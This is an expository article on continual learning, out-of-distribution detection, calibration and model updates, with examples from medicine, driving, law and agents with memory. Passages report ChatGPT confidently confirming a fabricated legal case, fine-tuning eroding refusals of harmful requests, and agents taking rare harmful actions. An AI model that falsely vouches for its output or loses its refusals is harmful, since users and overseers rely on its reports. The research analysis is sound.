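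The theorem describes a finished model and doesn't explain how to train one without forgetting. In the theorem, "new" also means only that an input belongs to a different learned task. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that belong to none of the tasks learned so far. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023), Lin, Shao and colleagues argue that an ordinary detector wastes information because it doesn't use the system's stored examples of the other tasks. Their method uses these examples to estimate a likelihood ratio, a comparison that $p(x)$ alone can't provide.

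### Every update changes what is new

A fox is new to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Once the classifier has also been trained on foxes, rejecting a fox as new is a false alarm. Each update can also change the scores for classes the classifier had already learned, so the old threshold for rejecting inputs may no longer suit them.

*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combined four methods for class-incremental learning with 15 detectors of new inputs. As the models learned more classes, they increasingly mistook inputs from old classes for new ones and assigned new inputs to recently learned classes. A model's confidence on old classes can be far too high and still be lower than its confidence on recent ones, so a confidence threshold rejects inputs from old classes first.

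The proposed remedy, BER, leaves the original network unchanged and trains an extra classifier on its features. It blends pairs of images from different recent classes and trains the classifier to treat the results as new. It also blends recent images with stored old ones, which makes the small store of old examples more varied, and trains the classifier to treat these blends as familiar.

*TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, July 2026) reported that a network can lose its ability to detect new inputs while still classifying old ones well. After training on CIFAR-10 in five stages, iCaRL, a replay-based network, still classified the first two classes accurately, but the AUROC for telling them from new images had fallen by 35 points. Their average energy score had dropped from about 18 to 6, while new images scored between 6 and 8. Replay had kept the old logits in the right order but not at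 their original level.

Across training methods, changes in the features correlated strongly with loss of accuracy (0.88) but only weakly with loss of the ability to detect new inputs (0.37). The weak correlation was not statistically significant, but the comparison included too few methods to rule out a real connection.

TOOD computes a separate score for the classes $C_t$ learned in each stage $t$, and shifts it to a common level:

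$$E_t(x) = \log \sum_{c \in C_t} e^{z_c}, \qquad S(x) = \max_t\,\bigl[E_t(x) + \mu_{\text{latest}} - \mu_t\bigr]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of $E_t$ over stored images from stage $t$. Suppose this average is 6 for an old stage and 16 for the latest. A familiar old image scores 6 on the old stage and 3 on the latest, while a new image scores 3 and 7. The ordinary energy score is about 6 for the familiar image and 7 for the new one, so the new image wrongly appears more familiar. TOOD adds 10 to the old stage's scores, which raises the familiar image to 16 and the new one to 13. Adding 10 to every image's final score would not have changed their order.

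The table gives the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 over all stages, for five ways of training the network.

| Training method | Energy score | TOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| BiC | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| DER | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| WA | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| LwF | 72.2% | 73.2% |

TOOD recovered most of the 35-point loss on iCaRL's first two classes but raised iCaRL's average by only 0.6 points. Its largest gain was with DER, where plain softmax confidence already scored 69.0%. Even then, the network missed 68.3% of new images at the usual threshold.

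TOOD also can't correct what ElAraby and colleagues call manifold crowding. As a network learns more classes, their features fill the space that used to separate familiar images from new ones. Over the five stages, the typical distance from a new image to the nearest familiar one fell by about 28%, and shifting the scores doesn't restore it.

### Language models and unknown subjects

Text classifiers can use the same scores as image classifiers, with similarly mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts by topic. At a threshold that caught 90% of unfamiliar texts, training on sample outliers reduced the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged from 42.4% to 4.9%. For a network that judged film reviews, the share fell from 74.9% to 27.3%.

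Li's group tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but at the usual threshold it failed to flag as new more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so missing its examples is an error only if a shifted input counts as new. Missing the QNLI examples is more clearly an error, because the task there is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

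Chatbots face a different problem because they have no fixed list of classes. A question about an obscure person's birthday uses ordinary words and phrasing, so a detector of unusual text would not flag it, even though the model doesn't know about the person. Other questions, such as who was king of France in 1950, have no answer. A system therefore needs a score for whether it can answer a question rather than how familiar the question looks.

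One such score is the agreement between answers in the check described earlier, where a model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Abstaining is the equivalent of an image detector rejecting an input. The check has the same weakness as softmax confidence, because a model that gives the same invented birthday twice will pass. Moon's results with small models suggest that such scores may also need recalibrating when the questions change.

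## What confident errors cost in medicine, driving and law

Overconfidence does harm when a person or program acts on an answer that would have been checked if the model's confidence had been accurate. Suppose a clinic uses a model to read 10,000 scans and automatically accepts every reading with a confidence above 95%. Of these readings, 6,000 are above the threshold, with an average confidence of 97%. If the model is calibrated, 180 of the accepted readings are wrong, but if only 80% are right, the clinic accepts 1,200 wrong readings.

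The difference of 1,020 errors isn't all due to overconfidence, because the second model is also less accurate. We can separate the two effects by keeping the second model's accuracy at 80% and lowering its confidence to match. The clinic then accepts none of the 6,000 readings automatically, and a doctor checks them all.

| Model | Accuracy on the 6,000 readings | Who checks them | Errors that remain |
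|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 97% confident | 97% | Nobody | 180 |
| Overconfident, 97% confident | 80% | Nobody | 1,200 |
| Calibrated, 80% confident | 80% | A doctor who corrects 70% of the errors and adds none | 360 |

Overconfidence therefore costs 840 errors, the gap between the last two rows. In general the cost is

$$N(1-a)\,r$$

where $N$ is the number of readings accepted, $a$ their accuracy, and $r$ the share of errors that a check would have corrected. If the doctor corrects only 20% of the errors, overconfidence costs 240. Accurate confidence also has a price, which here is 6,000 more scans for the doctor to read.

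The formula is the same whether or not new inputs caused the errors. But new inputs make $a$ hard to know in advance, because the clinic can only measure accuracy on cases it already has.

### Thresholds on medical questions

In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 1,373 medical exam questions. The model gave a probability of at least 90% to about 1,280 of its answers, and 86% of those were right. A clinic that accepted every answer at or above 90% would have accepted 180 of the model's 237 wrong answers. A calibrated model would have made at most 128 errors in that group.

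Most of the 237 errors came from questions without an answer. For 162 questions the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these were about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol made that choice for only 14 of the 162, which accounts for 148 of the errors. It was 94.6% accurate on questions that had an answer. The prompt did not warn that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study, adding such a warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions from about 4% to between 44% and 52%, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

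A stricter threshold would also have helped. The 53% of answers in which GPT-6 Sol was most confident were 94.2% accurate. Jev, a model trained to give calibrated probabilities, did no better when a similar share of its answers was accepted, although its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, compared with 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. A clinic that sets its threshold using its own labelled cases can therefore tolerate poor calibration, as long as the model's correct answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. When they don't, no threshold helps much. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev gave a probability of at least 90% to only 17% of its answers, and about a quarter of those were wrong.

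A threshold that suits one specialty may not suit another. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 exam questions each across 20 specialties. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration.

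Some models report almost the same confidence for every answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with dermatologists on 318 cases. The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and it barely changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. The paper concludes that clinics shouldn't use these ratings to decide which patients to refer.

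### New hospitals

Models usually lose accuracy when they are used at a new hospital, but many studies don't report what happens to their confidence. *NeuroPlast* describes a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna whose melanoma detection rate fell from 45.2% to 18.6% when it was tested on images from Barcelona. This drop is dangerous, but without confidence figures it isn't evidence of overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only 27 had tested a model on data from a new centre, where accuracy dropped by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Twelve of the 78 studies involved a regulated device, and only four of those published the calibration results relevant to its use.

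In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs. They used 191,027 chest X-rays from one collection for training and 1,835 from another hospital system for testing. The networks' AUROC, which measures how well they distinguish X-rays with each condition from those without it, fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. When the networks were wrong on the new X-rays, their average confidence was between 70% and 83%.

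Temperature scaling made the problem worse at the new hospital, where it raised the networks' average confidence in wrong answers to between 74% and 86%, while the overall expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed. The networks had been underconfident on the 202 original X-rays used to fit the temperature, so the correction increased their confidence.

Even a calibrated model gets some of its confident answers wrong, so high confidence in errors doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. For collapsed lungs at the new hospital, one of the networks had an average confidence of 83% in its errors but an ECE of only 0.022. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for fluid around the lungs, where the same network's ECE was 0.181.

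The other network's errors suggest why a network can make confident mistakes at a new hospital. It had focused on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where it correctly reported a collapsed lung with at least 90% confidence, and in all eight cases where it was equally confident but wrong. The researchers suspect it had learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the first collection instead of what they look like.

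A model's confidence can also fall when it should. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to sort brain tumours into 102 subtypes from microscope slides.

| Measure | Original hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Slides tested | 1,102 | 1,796 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 68% |
| Share of predictions with low confidence | 30% | 45% |
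| Accuracy of high-confidence predictions | 88% | 87% |

The system made more errors at the other hospitals but flagged more cases as doubtful, so its high-confidence predictions remained about as reliable. "High confidence" meant only above 50%, and 13% of those predictions were still wrong. The slides were also shifted inputs rather than wholly new ones, because the tumours belonged to subtypes on the system's list.

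*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for reading X-rays that confidently labelled an apple-shaped object in an artificial X-ray as a prosthesis. The error was due to a wholly new input, but it is a single staged example and doesn't indicate how often such errors reach patients.

### Rare diseases

For some rare diseases, models make so few correct diagnoses that better confidence estimates could barely help. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,000 patient records, 939 of which involved diseases affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. The best of eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers ranked the right disease first in only 4.6% of these cases. The models' stated confidence remained much too high.

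If a model is right in a share $p$ of cases and a clinic accepts a share $c$ of its answers, the accuracy of the accepted answers can't exceed

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

With $p = 0.046$ and $c = 0.1$, at most 46% of the accepted answers can be right, even if confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Calibration would still help by showing the clinic that it should accept none of these answers, but only a more accurate model could supply the missing diagnoses. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, put the right disease first in 22.4% of the cases it answered, which removes this particular limit.

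### Driving

The best-known investigations of automated driving found that systems failed in situations they weren't designed to handle, not that they were overconfident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object at different moments, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

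The software's changing labels suggest instability more than confidence. The board attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. It described this inattention as a typical effect of relying on automation, so the crash is better evidence about how well people supervise automation than about the software's confidence.

In an earlier crash, in 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot system drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The board found that the system did not identify the lorry and was not designed to identify one crossing the car's path. Neither finding concerns how certain the software was, so neither crash can support an estimate of the harm overconfidence causes on the road.

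### Law

In a 2024 evaluation by Dahl and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, leading language models invented legal citations and court decisions without any sign of doubt. They gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of specific questions about US federal court cases. Those models are now old, but Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that specialist legal research tools, which search real legal databases, gave false or unsupported answers to roughly 17% to 33% of questions. Both ranges include false statements about real cases as well as invented citations.

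Courts have punished lawyers for failing to check chatbot output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's injury suit, lawyers filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a cited case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

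That reply shows how false assurance can replace a check. Looking up the case would have exposed the error, so $r$, as defined in the clinic example, was close to 100%. The legal question was ordinary, and nothing about the incident suggests that the model failed because the input was unusual.

### How confidence changes what people believe

People often can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports experiments with 301 people. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

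The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made people trust the answers more but didn't help them spot errors.

People trusted answers much less when they began with "I am not sure" than when they began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's trust was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

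But people's own answers did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The participants were not experts, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. A doctor or lawyer given the same warning might be more able to correct the answer.

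### Whether clinicians catch errors

Experts also follow wrong advice, though less often when they have more experience. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

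If doctors in the clinic example corrected errors at these rates, between about 650 and 960 of the 1,200 wrong readings would remain after checking. The experiment was artificial, since the suggestions were wrong much more often than many clinics would accept. It also didn't vary the system's stated confidence, so it measured how much people relied on wrong advice, but not how much stated confidence adds to that reliance.

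Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictional patients, with ChatGPT's suggestions available to consult. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, that group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

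A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning would help. It gave 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage and a traffic light rating how reliable each suggestion was. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings, but it suggests that useful confidence information improves human checking.

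*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem, but they can increase it in other cases.

### Where advice helped, and what doubt costs

AI advice can improve results overall even when people don't catch every error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

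The sources acted as a signal of confidence, which both helped and hurt the physicians. When their first answer was right and the system's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the system, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

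A trial of AI help in lung pathology also found a benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 9.1% of 5,264 assisted readings changed from wrong to right, and that more readings improved than got worse. Results with general chatbots have been less consistent. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own opinion.

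Doubt can also do harm by leading people to ignore good advice. When the physicians in Chanda's study were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a model that hedges on every reply gives users no useful signal. In the clinic example, a model that gave every reading 60% confidence would send all 10,000 scans to the doctor and save no work.

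A cautious system can also exclude particular patients. Jiang's group tested a program that compares a patient's findings with profiles of known diseases and marks its most reliable diagnoses. It marked none for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although its accuracy for them was 19.4%, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. Patients at their first appointment tend to have few recorded findings, so they would seldom benefit from the marks.

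Withholding an answer can also cause errors. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI system withheld its output than when they had no AI system. The clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A system that abstains therefore needs to make clear that it has not assessed the case.

### When another program acts on the answer

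Many answers now go straight to another program, which may book an appointment, change a file or run a search without anyone reading the answer first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that confidence then determines whether the system acts, asks for help or stops. If the system is overconfident in a wrong answer at one step, the next step starts from that error.

Small errors accumulate quickly when each step of a task depends on the one before. If a task has five steps, each with accuracy $a$, and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is $a^5$.

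| Accuracy of each step | Five steps all right | Ten steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |

Suppose the system flags a step for help whenever its confidence drops below 90%. If each step has an 80% chance of being correct but the system reports 95% confidence, it never flags a step, and about two thirds of its five-step tasks contain at least one error. With calibrated confidence, it would report 80% and flag the first step. Real systems can do better if a later step detects an earlier mistake, or worse if a mistake makes later ones more likely.

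*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how a wrong judgement can spread through a business process. A program acts on the judgement, evaluates the result and makes a new plan, so the original error may affect all three. The argument is based on how such systems work, and the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

A second model used as a checker helps only if it catches the first model's errors. If both models learned the same false fact, the checker may approve the wrong answer with high confidence. When developers use one model's answers to train another, the new model can also learn the overconfident errors.

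An agent can have a low average calibration error and still take rare but serious actions. Suppose it takes a harmful action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. Its calibration error could be almost zero, yet over a million steps it would take about 100 such actions. To prevent them, a developer needs to limit what the agent can do as well as correct its confidence.

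## Is it safer to freeze a model or to keep updating it?

A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after release, keeps the behaviour its developers tested, but its training data goes out of date. Further training can keep a model current, but each round may weaken its old skills, calibration or safety training. The safer choice depends mostly on how fast the right answers change and how thoroughly the developer can test each new version.

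### How a frozen model goes out of date

A frozen model's answers can become wrong even if people keep asking the same questions. A state may move its voter registration deadline, or doctors may change the standard treatment for an infection. In the notation used earlier, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same, so a detector that monitors only inputs can't detect the change.

The model's confidence stays the same too. Suppose a model is 95% confident and 95% accurate at release, and a share $c$ of the right answers changes each year. If its wrong answers don't become right by luck, its accuracy after $t$ years is

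$$0.95\,(1-c)^t$$

With $c$ at 5%, accuracy falls to 86% after two years and 74% after five. Confidence stays at 95%, so after five years a model that started out perfectly calibrated is overconfident by more than 20 points, even though its weights haven't changed.

Predictions from frozen hospital models can drift in this way. In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues took seven models that predicted kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals and tested them, without updates, on admissions from the next nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The drift was worse in the regression models than in the neural network.

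Chatbots also give outdated answers. Before the US midterm elections, a study of seven chatbots found that 14% of the answers they gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). That figure doesn't measure the effect of freezing alone, because it combines outdated answers with other errors.

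In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) counted outdated answers separately from other errors. The researchers asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states. Of the 900 English answers, 6% presented old dates or rules as current, and another 6% were wrong in some other way. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% of the answers were outdated. The researchers chose the states partly because their election rules had changed recently or might soon change, so the national rate of outdated answers is probably lower. All six chatbots could search the web, so access to current information didn't fully solve the problem.

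In factories, the right settings can change after maintenance or with the seasons. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a program that checks a factory's control models every week. It retrains them if their performance has dropped too far, if the equipment has changed, or if enough new data has accumulated. It also compares new sensor readings with the training data, partly by means of the population stability index:

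$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of training readings in range $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of recent ones. If 50% of training readings and 70% of recent ones are above some temperature, the index is 0.17, which is a moderate shift by a common rule of thumb.

Like a detector of new inputs, the index can't detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. If a worn tool changes the best setting but not the sensor readings, the index stays at zero. Only the performance check would reveal the problem, and it needs recent cases with known outcomes.

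### What an update can break

Training a model on new data can add facts that a frozen model could not contain, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to what the training was meant to change.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for updates to software that plans a car's path. Training a planner called PlanTF on one group of traffic scenarios flipped the outcome between success and failure in 26–29% of the scenarios outside that group, but lowered the success rate on those scenarios by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. If 28% of outcomes flip and the success rate falls by 2 points, the planner newly fails in 15% of the scenarios and newly succeeds in 13%. Harmon's group found similar flips in language models whose average scores had barely changed.

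Newly broken cases may also be more dangerous than old failures, because people have learned to rely on the system there. If an update fixes a share $f$ of cases and breaks a share $b$, it reduces harm only when

$$f\,h_{\text{old}} > b\,h_{\text{new}}$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the average harm from a failure that users already knew about, and $h_{\text{new}}$ the harm from one they don't expect. An update that fixes 15% of cases and breaks 10% looks like an improvement. If the unexpected failures are twice as harmful, it makes matters worse.

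The result also depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. In simulated driving, the planner PlanTF showed no detectable forgetting when compared with its own score just after it had learned each group of scenarios. The average change was −0.007. But its score was 0.135 lower than the original planner's. The drop occurred while PlanTF was learning the new scenarios, which the first comparison leaves out. The original is the better baseline for a deployer because people were using that version.

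Small losses can also accumulate over many updates. *HERD* (2026) describes training a language model in 25 stages, with one limit on how far each stage could move the model from the previous checkpoint and another on how far it could drift from the original. With both limits, the model's mathematics score fell from 0.885 to 0.823. Without the second limit, it fell to 0.395. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could therefore approve 25 harmless-looking updates and end up with a much worse model.

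*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look for defects in factory products, warns that errors can build up in continually updated inspection systems. It recommends regular audits on recent products, with people checking the results.

### How safety training wears off

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and most fine-tuning data contain no examples of refusal. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that chat models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on widely used instruction data, even though the data were harmless and nobody meant to weaken the models. Jain's group offered a possible explanation the same year. If safety training is only a thin wrapper around the model's existing capabilities, unrelated training can displace it.

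Later experiments fit this account, though they test it less directly. The Qwen model that Padmanabhan's group trained on news stories became worse at following instructions. Models learn both instruction following and refusals in post-training, so refusals may be similarly fragile, but the group didn't measure them. Zheng's group restored a chat model's lost refusals with a little retraining, which is reassuring but only helps developers who notice the loss.

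Many developers might not notice. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters will naturally test it on discharge letters, where the model may have improved. To find out whether its refusals have survived, someone has to test those separately, and a small test can miss a real loss. If a model complies with a share $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all $n$ requests in a test is

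$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 3% and $n$ at 100, this is just under 5%. A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore consistent with a compliance rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes a perfect score on about 3,000 requests.

Self-generated replay, which protected other skills, might also protect refusals if the replayed text includes some. But freezing a model has its own safety risk, because if people find a weakness in its refusals, the developer can add filters around the model but can't train the weakness away.

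### Retraining from scratch

A developer can avoid the damage from sequential training by retraining from scratch on the old and new data together. Chen and colleagues consider this too expensive for frequent updates to large language models. Retraining also produces a different model, which may get different questions wrong even if its average score is higher, so the old test results no longer apply.

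A cheaper option is continual pre-training, which keeps training an existing model on new text. Chen and colleagues say its main risk is the loss of general ability. They rate replay as the most direct of the classical remedies, while separate modules need less storage than replay but slow answers slightly.

At each retraining, the factory program described above trains several candidate models, tests them on past data and keeps the one with the best score. This guards against a bad update, but it protects an old skill only if the test data include that skill. If a machine makes one product in winter and another in summer, a model that passed every test on summer data in July could still fail in January.

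### Looking facts up

Developers can also keep the weights frozen and store changing facts outside the model, for example in a database or on the web. When a deadline moves, someone edits one record. The edit can't damage the model's arithmetic or its refusals, and it is easy to reverse.

But the system still has to search, find the current record among older ones, and use it instead of the information in its weights. The outdated election answers show that this can fail even when search is available. Lookup also supplies facts more readily than skills. A model can get this year's tax rates from a database, but that alone won't enable it to handle an unfamiliar kind of tax return.

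Some systems therefore store lessons from experience as well as facts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) with frozen weights and an external memory. The memory recorded whether each attempt succeeded and what corrections people made afterwards. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as one using ordinary lookup. It also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

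### Agents that keep notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents with fixed weights gain from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

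A strong model might do well without learning anything, so the researchers ran each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

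The largest gain, 25.4%, came from keeping the whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the gain was 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system in the test. Agents also tended to hold on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent with frozen weights therefore still faces the stability–plasticity problem, because it must decide what to keep and what to replace in its notes.

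Whether notes help also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AgentCL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, covers programming, research and language reasoning. It compares sequences of tasks arranged so that parts of earlier solutions are useful later with sequences that don't guarantee this overlap. Differences between memory designs were clear only in the arranged sequences. Without guaranteed overlap, or on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

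*AdMem* (2026) likewise reports that adding earlier kinds of memory often harmed agents, while long-term memory helped when similar tasks came back. An office assistant that processes the same forms every week is therefore a better candidate for long-term memory than a general chatbot.

Notes can be costly to use. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) describes KEEL, a system whose stored lessons raised task pass rates by 4.2 to 21.7 percentage points across three models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated cost per task also rose, from $0.19 to $0.80. Some of the gain in such systems may come from the extra computation rather than the memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent that has memory with one that has no memory but uses the same amount of computation, and with one that uses ordinary lookup.

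### Frozen weights, changing behaviour

An agent with a memory can get worse even when its weights are frozen. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran more than 400 simulations of agents over 50 to 200 sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy generally declined over the sessions.

They traced the decline to several causes. An agent that keeps condensing its notes may drop a figure it will need later. As similar notes pile up, it may retrieve one client's budget when someone asks about another's. It may keep enforcing a dietary restriction that the user has lifted. Replacing the model that writes the notes also made some agents lose facts they had previously kept, although memory systems that stored and retrieved past records were almost unaffected. The agents could still give fluent replies after losing the relevant fact, so users would have had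 little warning.

These causes need different fixes. To tell them apart, Zhu and colleagues asked an agent the same questions with its own memory, with perfect retrieval from its own notes, and with the original records. Suppose its accuracy is 50%, 70% and 90%, respectively. Better retrieval would then recover 20 points and better note-taking another 20. The remaining 10 points are errors the model makes even when given the right information, and only these require a better model.

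Release tests on a frozen model don't cover an agent whose saved notes keep changing. The deployer has to repeat the tests during use, much as they would for a model whose weights change. The advantage of notes is that people can read them, correct them and restore an earlier copy.

### How regulators treat updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effect they may have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

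This avoids the delay and expense of a fresh review, which is one reason to leave an outdated model in use. How much protection the plan gives depends on its tests. The agency's summary of its guidance calls for validation and an impact assessment, but doesn't specify a test of earlier skills or calibration. The guidance is also only a recommendation, so device makers aren't legally required to follow it.

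The European Union's AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives. Providers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

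Those provisions don't mention calibration or require a provider to retest earlier skills one by one. A provider that reported steady average accuracy might satisfy them even if an update had changed a quarter of the individual outcomes. Prediction sets can also lose their promised coverage after an update while accuracy holds steady.

Device makers and providers can write stricter tests into their own plans. A clinic's supplier could keep a fixed set of old cases out of training, run every new version on them, and compare each answer with that of the version regulators first approved. The supplier could also use these cases to check whether answers given with 90% confidence were still right 90% of the time. The cases would need to be relabeled from time to time, because the right answers can change.
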